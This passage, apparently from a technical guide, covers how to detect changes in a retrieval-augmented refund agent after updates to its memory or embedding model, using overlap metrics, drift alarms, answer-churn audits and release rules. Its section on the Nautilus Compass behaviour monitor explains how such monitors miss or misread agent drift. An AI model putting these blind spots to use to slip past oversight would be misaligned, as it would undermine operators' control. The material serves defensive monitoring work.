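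Tied scores distort RBO. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 77% of the result files that research groups submitted to a web search competition between 2009 and 2014. In an agent's memory, duplicate entries have the same vector and tie exactly. Breaking ties by identifier makes two lists look more alike than their scores justify, while breaking them at random adds noise. One of Corsi and Urbano's versions of RBO avoids both problems by averaging over every possible order of the tied entries.

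### Margins and scores

The measures above register a change only after it has happened. The score margin can show that one is close. If $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the entry at rank $k$, the margin is

$$m_k = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}.$$

For the refund query, $m_1 = 0.82 - 0.79 = 0.03$. The shop can estimate how many results a small disturbance could change by counting the probes with margins below 0.01. When the labels name a forbidden entry, a signed margin is more informative. A's score minus B's was +0.03 before the shop upgraded the embedding model and −0.04 afterward. Only the sign of this difference is comparable across embedding models.

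An operator can also watch the distribution of scores across all queries, such as the distribution of each query's top score. A general fall may mean that customers are asking about subjects the memory doesn't cover, or that part of the index is missing. This check would not have revealed the refund problem, because the top score hardly changed.

### Why the distance a vector moves is a poor alarm

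An entry's rank depends on where its vector lies relative to the query's vector and those of other entries. All of these vectors can move together without changing the ranking, so measuring how far each entry's vector has moved is not a substitute for running the searches.

In two dimensions, turning a vector $(x, y)$ by 90 degrees gives $(-y, x)$. The dot product of the two is $-xy + yx = 0$, so the vector's cosine similarity with its old self is 0, as if the two had nothing in common. An embedding with an even number of coordinates can be turned in the same way, one pair of coordinates at a time. If $R$ is this rotation and it applies to queries as well as entries, then

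$$(Rq)\cdot(Re) = q \cdot e$$

for every query $q$ and entry $e$. Every score stays the same, and so does every exact ranking. Something close to this can happen when a team retrains an embedding model from a different random start, because training largely determines the similarities between vectors and leaves their overall orientation open.

Now suppose the query vector stays still while A's vector turns about 2 degrees away from it and B's turns about 2 degrees towards it.

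| Change | Cosine of A and B with their old selves | Score of A | Score of B | Entry delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | A |
| Every vector turns 90 degrees | 0 | 0.82 | 0.79 | A |
| A and B turn about 2 degrees | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.81 | B |

*Invented figures.*

An alarm on vector distance would go off in the harmless case and stay silent when the agent starts approving refunds it should escalate.

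Vector distance is still useful for detecting a change in the embedding model. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, embedded the same texts five times with each of three models and got identical vectors every time. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers moved the vectors by only about 0.0006. If the vectors of a few fixed texts suddenly move much further than that, the company hosting the model has probably replaced it or changed how the text is prepared. The shop should then run its probes to check whether the change matters.

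### Distribution tests on vectors

A related approach compares the whole collection of vectors with an earlier one. A tutorial by ApXML, a website that teaches machine learning, recommends several statistical tests for this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|,$$

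where $F(x)$ is the fraction of values at or below $x$. If four old scores are 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and four new ones are 0.60, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.83, then half the new scores but none of the old ones lie at or below 0.65, and $D = 0.5$. With so few values, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 77% of the time.

The test handles one number at a time, so an operator has to apply it to each coordinate of a vector separately. With 1,000 coordinates and a 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have changed even if none has.

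Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors at once. It uses a function $k(x, y)$, called a kernel, that measures how similar two vectors are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random vectors from the old collection, and $y$ and $y'$ are random vectors from the new one. If the collections have the same distribution, vectors are as similar across them as within them, and the squared MMD is 0. With a suitable kernel, any difference between the distributions makes it positive. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the operator repeatedly shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and recomputes it. Ning and Li point out that their measure of answer changes has the same structure, with answers in place of vectors. When they count only exact matches as similar, their measure is half the squared MMD.

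Neither test checks which text belongs to which vector. If a bug swapped the vectors of A and B, the collection of vectors would be unchanged and both tests would return 0, but a search that should find A would return B. Both tests would also miss the deletion of A from a memory of 100,000 entries, because only one vector would disappear. Conversely, the 90-degree rotation would probably trigger both tests even though it changes no search results. These tests are better suited to detecting when a large batch of unusual documents arrives.

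The tutorial also recommends the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It treats a PSI below 0.1 as no significant shift and one above 0.25 as a major shift, without citing evidence that these limits suit retrieval. They cannot suit every sample size, because the expected PSI when nothing has changed is roughly $(B-1)(1/N + 1/M)$ for $B$ bins and samples of size $N$ and $M$. With ten bins and 100 vectors in each sample, that is 0.18, so PSI would usually exceed 0.1 even without a shift. With 10,000 vectors in each, it is 0.002, and a real but modest shift could remain far below 0.1.

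### The noise floor and the threshold

The threshold for an alarm depends on how much results vary when nobody has changed anything. To measure this noise floor, the operator runs the full probe set several times on one frozen snapshot, including after a restart and on each machine that serves searches.

Repeating a search sometimes returns identical results, but an operator can't assume it will. Ning and Li ran 1,800 retrievals twice, and each pair returned the same documents in the same order. Wang and Tallent rebuilt several types of index five times with fixed random seeds and also got identical results. But *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) reports less stable systems. Over five repeated calls, the average Jaccard similarity of the retrieved texts ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 for ordinary vector search, depending on the dataset, and from 0.54 to 0.99 for search through a knowledge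 graph.

If repeated runs on unchanged memory agree, any later difference reflects a real change, and the threshold only has to separate changes that matter from those that don't. The shop could raise an alarm as soon as a high-stakes probe stops returning a required entry or returns a forbidden one. If retrieval is noisy, it could repeat the probe a few times before raising the alarm.

A memory in use changes every day, so averages across the probe set need a second baseline that accounts for ordinary additions. Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, about 80% of each query's original top 50 results remained. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so they took roughly the share of places expected if they resembled the old ones. With one index type, the share that remained ranged from 64% to 92% between queries.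 The remaining documents always kept their relative order. An alarm triggered by any fall in overlap would therefore go off after every large but harmless addition.

Suppose that during 30 days of ordinary operation, the shop's daily Jaccard similarity with the previous day averages 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The shop might set the alarm at 0.94, three standard deviations below the average. If the daily values followed a normal distribution, a false alarm would occur on about 0.1% of days. Thirty days are too few to confirm this rate, because even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be nearly 10% of days.

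Thresholds don't transfer well between systems. When Caspari and colleagues compared embedding models, the overlap between the models' results fluctuated most at small values of k and was generally lower on larger collections. For one pair of models, the top-ten Jaccard similarity was about 0.6 on a small dataset and 0.18 on one with 171,000 documents.

### Many checks, every day

A threshold that seems strict for one check may be too loose for twenty. If the shop runs 20 independent checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

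$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.18.$$

With false alarms on about 66 days a year, staff would probably begin to ignore the alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. At 0.05% per check, the daily chance falls back to about 1%, but each check needs a larger change before it raises an alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Running fewer checks is often better. Jaccard similarity and RBO on the same lists give largely the same information, so the shop could use one for the alarm and keep the other for investigation.

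Repeating a check over time also makes false alarms more likely. Even a single daily check with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so they can't be used to check every day and stop when the result looks bad.

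CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method designed for repeated checks. It adds up small shortfalls that would not trigger an alarm individually:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - \kappa\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is today's value, $\mu_0$ is the normal average and $\kappa$ is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. With the shop's average of 0.97, $\kappa = 0.005$ and $h = 0.04$, a fall to a steady 0.955 adds 0.01 a day to $S_t$ and triggers the alarm on the fifth day. The fixed threshold of 0.94 would not have triggered an alarm. If days are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about every 336 days on average.

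Anytime-valid tests instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, describe one as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system errs more often than it should. If $b$ is the permitted error rate and $M_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth is

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t (M_t - b)\big),$$

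where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known. With $b = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct result multiplies it by 0.8. If errors occur exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore an alarm with a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, and three errors at the start would be enough to trigger it.

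This guarantee holds only if the chance of an error stays within the permitted rate regardless of earlier results. Fixed probes break that condition because a probe that fails today will probably fail tomorrow for the same reason. A fresh random sample of live queries suits the method better, but someone then has to judge whether each result was correct.

An anytime-valid test can raise far too many false alarms when its assumptions are broken, as Han and Qu (2026) found in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*. They used one to monitor systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. With a 5% error limit, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. The same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the test's assumptions. CUSUM-type detectors also raised an alarm in all 135 runs.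 The values were not independent because consecutive forecasts shared most of their data, and daily probes of a slowly changing memory will not be independent either. Han and Qu recommend that, before relying on the theoretical rate, users run a monitor on data with no known change for as long as they plan to use it and count its alarms.

### Evidence from retrieval systems

There is little published evidence on how well such alarms work for retrieval. Dubey and Huo tested their alarm by replaying a language model's results on multiple-choice exam questions. With a total error limit of 5%, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a change judged harmful in an audit, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. However, it monitors whether the system's set of possible answers includes the correct one, so it needs a verified answer for each question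 it counts. A shop that verified 50 refunds a day would take 100 days to reach 5,000.

*Re:CAP*, by Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026), describes the closest thing to a tested routine for checking retrieval itself. The method first lists the topics covered by a system's answer to a logged query. A language model then writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, the same retrieval system searches for them, and a judging model checks whether the results add anything new. The number of new topics, or gaps, indicates how much the original search missed. Joshi and colleagues advise running this on a fixed sample of queries before every change to the index, embedding model or ranking, and comparing the results.

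They also found that recall had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points across three identical runs on a benchmark, and they treat a fall of at least 5 points as a real deterioration. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 2.7 points, but 5 points would still exceed it. The harder problem is that measuring recall requires labels, which their two live systems lacked. Without labels, an operator has only the gap measures. The average number of gaps differed between keyword search and a better hybrid search by only 1.5 times its noise. The share of topics that were gaps was steadier, but it averaged 0.991 and 0.955 on the live systems, which leaves little room for it to rise when retrieval gets worse. An audit costs between $0.59 and $2.05 per query on the benchmarks, and changing the judging model requires a new baseline.

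An overlap alarm may correctly detect a change in retrieval that does no harm. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses web search to judge answers. Repeating 2,000 questions about three months later returned very different pages, with average top-three Jaccard similarities of 0.30 and 0.24 on two datasets. Yet decision thresholds set on the old results still kept the error rate below its target. The web usually has several pages with the same information, whereas the refund agent's memory has one current rule and one obsolete one. A fall in average overlap is reason for the shop to investigate, but if even one high-stakes probe no longer retrieves entry A, that is reason to stop a release.

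## Measuring whether answers and actions changed

Once probes show that retrieval has changed, the operator needs to know whether the agent behaves differently. Comparing its accuracy on a fixed set of tasks before and after an update can miss this, because accuracy can stay level while many answers change. Suppose the refund agent handles 180 of 200 test cases correctly both times. It may have repeated the same 20 errors, or it may have fixed all 20 and made 20 new ones. Accuracy also stays level when one wrong answer replaces another, for example if the agent used to refuse a valid refund and now pays it twice.

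Comparing individual answers from one run before and one run after the update has the opposite problem, because it also counts ordinary variation between identical runs as change.

### Excess answer churn

Ning and Li correct for this ordinary variation with a method they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. It collects two answers to each question from the old snapshot, $L_a$ and $L_b$, and two from the new one, $H_a$ and $H_b$. A similarity function $k$ gives 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For question $i$, the agreement within snapshots, $w_i$, compares the old answers with each other and the new answers with each other. The agreement across snapshots, $c_i$, compares each old answer with each new one:

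$$w_i = \frac{k(L_a, L_b) + k(H_a, H_b)}{2} \qquad\qquad c_i = \frac{k(L_a, H_a) + k(L_a, H_b) + k(L_b, H_a) + k(L_b, H_b)}{4}$$

Excess answer churn is the average gap between the two over all $N$ questions:

$$\widehat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - c_i)$$

The table applies these formulas to four possible results for a $300 refund.

| Old snapshot | New snapshot | $w_i$ | $c_i$ | $w_i - c_i$ |
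|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate, escalate | Escalate, escalate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Escalate, escalate | Approve, approve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Escalate, escalate | Escalate, approve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Escalate, approve | Escalate, approve | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

*Invented results.*

The negative value in the last row is due to chance. If the agent picks each action half the time in both snapshots, other samples give positive values, and the average over many such questions is zero. An operator who discarded the negative values would therefore overstate the churn.

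Excess churn is also not the percentage of questions whose answer changed. When agreement means choosing the same action, the expected contribution of one question is

$$D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big(p_{\text{old}}(y) - p_{\text{new}}(y)\big)^2,$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of action $y$. An agent that switches completely from escalating to approving contributes 1. An agent that used to escalate every time and now approves in 10% of runs contributes only 0.01, because the formula squares the shift. A low figure therefore doesn't rule out an occasional dangerous action, and the shop has to count those separately.

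### A larger corpus and 400 questions

Ning and Li tried the audit by enlarging the corpus of a question-answering system from one part of a web collection to all seven. They selected 400 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, without looking at any results. They saved the retrieved documents before generating answers, so differences between repeats came only from the language model. They then used a judging model to compare the meanings of the answers, without indicating to it which snapshot had produced each answer or which answer was correct.

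Answers agreed in meaning 89.125% of the time within snapshots and 78.875% of the time across them, an excess churn of 10.25 percentage points. A single run before and after would have shown 21.1% of answers disagreeing, about twice the corrected figure. Comparing wording would have been far more misleading, since 81.2% of answers differed across snapshots even after light normalisation of the text. But 74.75% also differed between repeats within a snapshot, so the excess was only 6.4 points.

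Accuracy fell only slightly, although many answers changed. Ning and Li measured it by exact match, which requires the whole answer to match a reference answer. Of 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 went from a match to a non-match and 34 went the other way, a net fall of 1.5 points. In another 155, the answer changed in meaning but didn't match the reference before or after, so accuracy was unaffected. These counts include some differences due to ordinary variation.

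The accuracy measure probably explains part of the contrast. Exact match counts a correct but wordy answer as wrong, and only 15.1% of answers matched when the system could search the whole collection. A more lenient measure might have detected more of the changes.

The two other tests also found positive excess churn.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
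| Questions | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Excess churn in meaning, points (95% interval) | 10.25 (7.2 to 13.4) | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.5) | 8.75 (4.0 to 14.25) |
| Change in exact match, points | −1.5 | +1.25 | +3.0 |
| Stable flips | 40 | 5 | 6 |

*Source: Ning and Li. The second model answered a subset of the 400 questions.*

The effect on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was small. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, so an operator could not have used it to estimate churn.

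### Stable flips

A stable flip is a question on which the two old answers agree, the two new answers agree, and no old answer agrees with a new one. The 40 stable flips on Natural Questions account for 10 of the 10.25 points of excess churn, so a person could review nearly all of the net change by reading 40 pairs of answers. In 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the reference answer, so the exact-match score did not change on those questions.

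A stable flip can occur by chance. If each question is run twice per snapshot, an agent that chooses at random between two possible answers in both snapshots produces an apparent stable flip with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$. About 87 questions answered this way would account for all the disagreement between repeated answers in Ning and Li's test, and they would produce about 11 false flips. That is a rough upper limit, since the agent probably favours one answer on most unstable questions. With five runs per snapshot, the chance of a false flip falls to 0.2%. The shop could therefore run every case twice per snapshot and collect more answers only for the cases that flip. It should leave the extra answers out of the excess-churn figure, because it selected those cases for having flipped.

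Retrieval overlap poorly predicted which answers would flip. On TriviaQA, the old and new top-eight lists shared an average of 1.09 documents, fewer than on Natural Questions, yet 94.6% of answer pairs kept their meaning. On Natural Questions, the lists shared slightly fewer documents for questions that flipped than for the rest (0.83 against 1.23), but statistical tests of this link were inconclusive.

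Some flips reversed in Ning and Li's comparison, which included an intermediate snapshot with three parts of the collection. Twelve questions flipped between the one-part and three-part snapshots and again between the three-part and seven-part snapshots. Six of these returned to the original answer, so comparing only the first and last snapshots would have missed them. Comparing each release only with the one before can miss small changes that add up over several releases. It is safer to compare each release with both its predecessor and a fixed older snapshot.

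These results come from one model family, two English benchmarks and one order of adding documents. Ning and Li propose using the audit for changes to an agent's memory but have not tested that use. Retrieval also did not improve accuracy, as the model matched more reference answers without any documents (17.6%) than with the full collection. The refund agent depends on its memory for the rules, so it may be more sensitive to changes in what it retrieves.

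An audit also needs enough cases to detect small changes. If the shop's results varied as much as those on Natural Questions, an audit of 200 cases would have a 95% interval of about 4.4 points either side of the estimate, so an excess churn of 3 points would be statistically indistinguishable from none.

### From answers to actions

For an agent that acts, the shop can record which action it chose and skip the comparison of wording. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed language models by cost and risk, define a drift statistic for this:

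$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ of the system chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. The probability is over the requests $\mathcal{D}$ that the system handles, and the operator estimates it on a fixed test set. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements.

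As written, the statistic includes ordinary variation between runs. The shop can remove that variation by running each case twice per snapshot and putting the outcomes into Ning and Li's formulas, with $k = 1$ when two outcomes are the same. Ordinary code can compare the outcomes, so the shop doesn't need a judging model.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic misses any change within one type of outcome. If the agent approved a $30 refund before the update and a $300 refund after it, both count as approvals. The shop should therefore also compare important details, such as the amount and the recipient.

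Changes in outcome also differ greatly in how much harm they do. In the following example, the outcome changes in 10 of 200 cases, so the drift statistic is 5%.

| Change | Cases | Loss per case | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve → escalate, unnecessarily | 8 | $6 of staff time | $48 |
| Escalate → approve, wrongly | 2 | $300 | $600 |

*Invented figures.*

The two wrong approvals account for 93% of the loss in the table, which counts only the shop's loss. Abbas and colleagues would instead count the net damage of a mistaken refund to everyone affected, which is smaller because the customer gains most of what the shop loses. They also argue that some harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, have no defensible price. For those harms, an operator should set a maximum probability that applies regardless of gains elsewhere. Showing that a system stays under such a limit takes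 many runs. Even after 300 independent runs without a disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Testing by slices

An average can also hide a group of tasks where the agent has become worse. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) divide a test set into groups of similar tasks, called slices, and compare failure rates in each. They tested coding agents on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified before and after four changes of model or prompt.

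| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

*Source: Muse and colleagues.*

Three of the four changes raised the overall success rate, yet each made the agent fail more often on some slices. None of the changes involved retrieval, but a new embedding model could have the same mixed effect.

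The number of damaged slices is probably too high. Muse and colleagues built slices of 5 to 19 tasks so that the old version solved nearly all or failed nearly all the tasks in each slice, then counted any rise in failures as a regression. A slice on which the old version solved every task can only stay the same or get worse. If each task in a five-task slice of this kind had a 5% chance of failing on a rerun, the slice would appear to have regressed 23% of the time even if nothing had changed.

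Their tool, CASPER, also ranks slices by how likely they are to have regressed, so a team with little time can test the likeliest ones first. It runs up to four tasks per slice on the new version and looks for changes in how the agent works, such as the share of a run it spends on testing. With four tasks per slice, the rankings scored 0.58 to 0.61 on a measure of how early the regressed slices appeared, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order. That is a real improvement, but running four tasks from each of 52 slices already means running 208 of the 500 tasks.

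The shop could more simply define slices by topic and consequence before running tests, such as refunds above the approval limit, gift cards and changes of address. It should compare the change in each slice with the difference between repeated runs of the old snapshot. In a slice of ten cases, one extra failure raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points, so a small slice works better as a list of cases that must pass than as a percentage.

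In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) set a separate pass mark for each category of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured data must have the correct format, and no output may break a security rule. They tried the approach by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Authentication and database functions mostly remained stable across models, while tasks with structured output changed more. They chose their pass marks by intuition and describe calibration as an open problem.

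### Agents that take many steps

In a longer run, an agent's first action affects what it sees next. One outdated rule might lead the refund agent to approve a payment, tell the customer and close the case, with no later step where anyone would notice the mistake. Or it might look up the order, find a note about the current limit and correct itself. Ning and Li therefore warn against treating churn measured on single answers as an estimate of churn over whole runs, or as a lower bound on it.

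The closest evidence comes from experiments that insert a memory and follow its effects. Chen, Bai and Yuille (*The Compliance Trap*, 2026) ran five models on 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Each model attempted each task from the same starting state with and without a short memory, and the software always chose the model's most probable output to limit random variation. Some of the memories gave plausible but wrong advice. The agent saw them at the first step only, at every step, or only after it had taken a few actions.

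Wrong advice shown at every step lowered the success rate of all five models, by as much as 20.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B. For that model, showing the advice at every step was significantly worse than showing it once. Advice shown late had little effect, probably because the runs were short (a median of about seven steps). The damage from a bad entry may therefore depend on how often retrieval returns it during a run, which a probe that searches only once would not measure.

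The models followed the wrong advice in their first action about equally often, in 63% to 72% of tasks, but the damage on those tasks differed. Success fell from 49.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 23.4% to 21.3% for the weakest model, whose success rate was already low. For three of the five models, the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some agents got back onto a correct path after following the advice, but this did not lead to completed tasks.

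These figures overstate how much memory usually matters. Chen and colleagues chose the 77 tasks because memory had already changed the result for at least one of two Qwen models. On 684 WebArena tasks with automatically generated memories, success fell by 1.9 points for one of those models and rose by 1.7 for the other. The experiment also inserted memories directly, so it can't measure how often a change in retrieval would lead an agent to retrieve bad ones.

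*MemDev-Bench* (2026) looks for similar harm in coding agents. It uses 76 tasks that an agent without memory solved in all three attempts, so that a failure with memory is less likely to be chance. Chance failures are still possible, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time. People therefore read the failed runs from five memory systems and attributed a failure to memory only where memory had visibly shaped the decision that failed. In some of the 115 cases they found, the agent copied an old solution that rested on outdated or otherwise unsuitable assumptions. In others, it kept following the old solution despite evidence against it. Unsuitable assumptions were the most common fault when the retrieved history was relevant to the task, so an agent can score well on retrieval and still be harmed by its memory.

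For the refund agent, the most useful comparison is the final state: who received money, how much, and whether a supervisor approved it. Two runs can reach the same state by different routes, so counting every difference in route as churn would produce many false alarms. When the final states differ, the shop can look for the first step where the actions diverged. That step may come well after the agent received the changed entry, as it often did in Xu and colleagues' coding runs.

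Such tests need a copy of the shop's systems, or the agent will pay real refunds. The shop also has to restore the memory before every run. Otherwise the agent could retrieve notes from an earlier run, and the runs would not be independent.

### Other causes of a changed result

A company that hosts a language model can change the model but keep the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report that faults such as misrouting, which affected up to 16% of requests, degraded Claude Sonnet 4 although customers' software still called it in the same way. In their own trial, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, but one it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the failure.

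If the shop compared April's answers with answers saved in March, it would attribute a change at the model's host to its own update. It should instead alternate between runs of the old and new snapshots over the same period, so that any change at the host affects both. Ning and Li varied the order of their calls for this reason. The shop can also resend a few saved inputs that already contain the retrieved text. Those calls don't use retrieval, so a shift in the answers beyond ordinary variation points to the language model or its host.

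The judging model is another source of false changes. Ning and Li had a second model, from a different company, rejudge the answers to 50 questions. The two judges agreed on 95.7% of the pairs, but measured excess churn on the same answers rose from 9.5 to 11.0 points. Operators who replace the judge should have the new one judge the old answers too. Since no people checked these judgements, operators should also keep a few hundred pairs labelled by their own staff and test every new judge on them.

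A behaviour monitor may itself depend on an embedding model, as *Nautilus Compass* does. It is meant to warn when a coding agent drifts from a user's instructions. The tool computes the cosine similarity between each user message and two lists of example sentences, one describing good working habits and the other mistakes. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average for the three closest bad ones. The tool raises an alert if the score falls below −0.032 or any bad example reaches a similarity of 0.538.

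Changing the embedding model changes these scores even if the agent behaves as before. In a test with 100 invented messages, the developers replaced only the embedding model, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the tool scores a random good message above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This upgrade improved the tool, but the alert limits are fixed similarity values, which may not suit a new model because embedding models don't share a scale. If the shop used one embedding model for both memory and monitor, an upgrade could change the agent's behaviour and the tool that detects the change at the same time. The monitor should keep its own fixed embedding model, or the shop should recalibrate it separately.

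*Nautilus Compass* would also miss the wrong refund, because it scores what the user writes, and the customer's request is the same before and after the upgrade. There is little evidence of its accuracy on new messages. The developers obtained a later AUC of 0.92 after adding examples based on errors from the same test. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for separate messages from real sessions, but its section on that test lists the results as still to be published.

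### A release rule

Ning and Li recommend reporting excess churn alongside utility (how well the system does its job) and having people review the changes with the greatest impact. They don't set a general limit on churn, because many changes are improvements. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test suite after any change to the language model, prompt or retrieval ranking and after major changes to the documents. Software can run the tests, but experts decide whether to accept the results. Zhou also advises organisations to decide in advance which results will block a release, since tests without such rules may have no effect.

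For the refund agent, a reasonable rule would have four parts:

1. Run every test case at least twice on each snapshot, in alternating order, and keep all answers, including failures. Rerunning only the answers that look wrong would distort the estimate of ordinary variation.
2. Block the release if any run takes a forbidden action, such as approving a refund over the limit without a supervisor. Run these high-stakes cases more often than the rest.
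3. Block the release if the share of cases handled correctly falls by more than an agreed margin, either overall or in an important slice.
4. Have someone who knows the shop's rules review every stable flip, without being told which snapshot produced which action. If excess churn is above its usual level, which the shop can learn from earlier routine updates, review a sample of the other changed cases too.

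The last step doesn't depend on whether the average is statistically significant. In a set of 200 cases, a complete flip on the $300 refund would add only half a percentage point to excess churn.

Suppose the shop applies the rule to its new embedding model, with 200 cases and 800 runs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases handled correctly | 90% before, 92.5% after |
| Agreement within snapshots | 96% |
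| Agreement across snapshots | 91.5% |
| Excess churn | 4.5 points |
| Stable flips | 9 (six better, two equally good, one worse) |

*Invented results.*

The shop stops the release, even though accuracy alone would justify it, because the one case that changed for the worse is the $300 refund, which the agent now approves without a supervisor. The shop removes entry B from the memory and runs the whole set again, because deleting an entry also changes the corpus.

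## Checking a change of embedding model

The refund agent failed its release test even though the shop had re-embedded every entry correctly. A shop can also get the switch itself wrong, most simply by embedding queries with the new model while the index still holds vectors from the old one. The numbers in a query vector then don't correspond to the numbers at the same positions in a stored vector. The search still scores the entries and returns k of them, but the ranking has little to do with what the texts mean.

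Google's latest change of embedding model makes this mistake easy. In April 2026, Google made gemini-embedding-2 generally available as the successor to gemini-embedding-001. Google's developer documentation page *Embeddings* describes the two models' vector spaces as "incompatible" and tells anyone who upgrades to re-embed all their data. An index normally rejects a vector of the wrong length, but both models produce 3,072 numbers per text by default, so the index accepts vectors from either.

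If the two embedding spaces were unrelated, the cosine similarity between a new query and an old entry would be like that between two random directions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. The best score among 6,000 entries would be about 0.07. The refund agent would receive an almost arbitrary entry, such as the note about delivery times. If its retrieval policy required a score of at least 0.5, it would receive nothing and act without any rule. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random directions, so actual scores may be higher, and the same few entries may come up for unrelated questions.

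A retired model fails more visibly. After Google shut down text-embedding-004 in January 2026, a developer reported in a forum thread, *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), that requests to it returned errors, and asked whether gemini-embedding-001 was now the mandatory replacement. Changing the model's name in the query code can make the error go away, but if the new vectors happen to have the right length, retrieval will still fail without producing an error.

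### Other differences between Google's two models

Re-embedding everything with the old code would also go wrong, because Google changed how the caller states a text's purpose. With gemini-embedding-001, the purpose, such as "retrieval query" or "retrieval document", goes in a separate parameter. The new model doesn't support that parameter, so the caller writes the purpose into the text, with one format for queries and another for stored documents.

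The two models also handle lists differently. If a program sends a list of 100 texts, gemini-embedding-001 returns 100 vectors, but gemini-embedding-2 returns one vector for the whole list unless the program wraps each text separately or uses the batch service. A script that attached this vector to the first text and went on to the next list would reduce a memory of 6,000 entries to 60. Counting the entries after the rebuild would reveal the loss.

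The third difference is in normalisation, which means scaling a vector to length 1. Google normalises the full 3,072 numbers from both models, but many operators request shorter vectors to save space. The new model normalises those too, while users of the old one have to do it themselves. Forgetting to do so makes no difference to cosine similarity, but some indexes rank by the dot product, which also depends on length. Suppose the query vector has length 1, entry A has a cosine of 0.82 and a length of 0.70, and entry B has a cosine of 0.79 and a length of 0.75:

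$$0.82 \times 0.70 = 0.574 \qquad\qquad 0.79 \times 0.75 = 0.593$$

B ranks first only because its vector is longer. Switching to the new model would remove this error, and the shop might credit the change in ranking to the model's better handling of language.

Finally, the input limit rises from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so a team may want to store longer chunks of its documents. It is better to change the chunk length separately from the model, because otherwise the team can't tell which change altered the results.

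### How long the old model remains available

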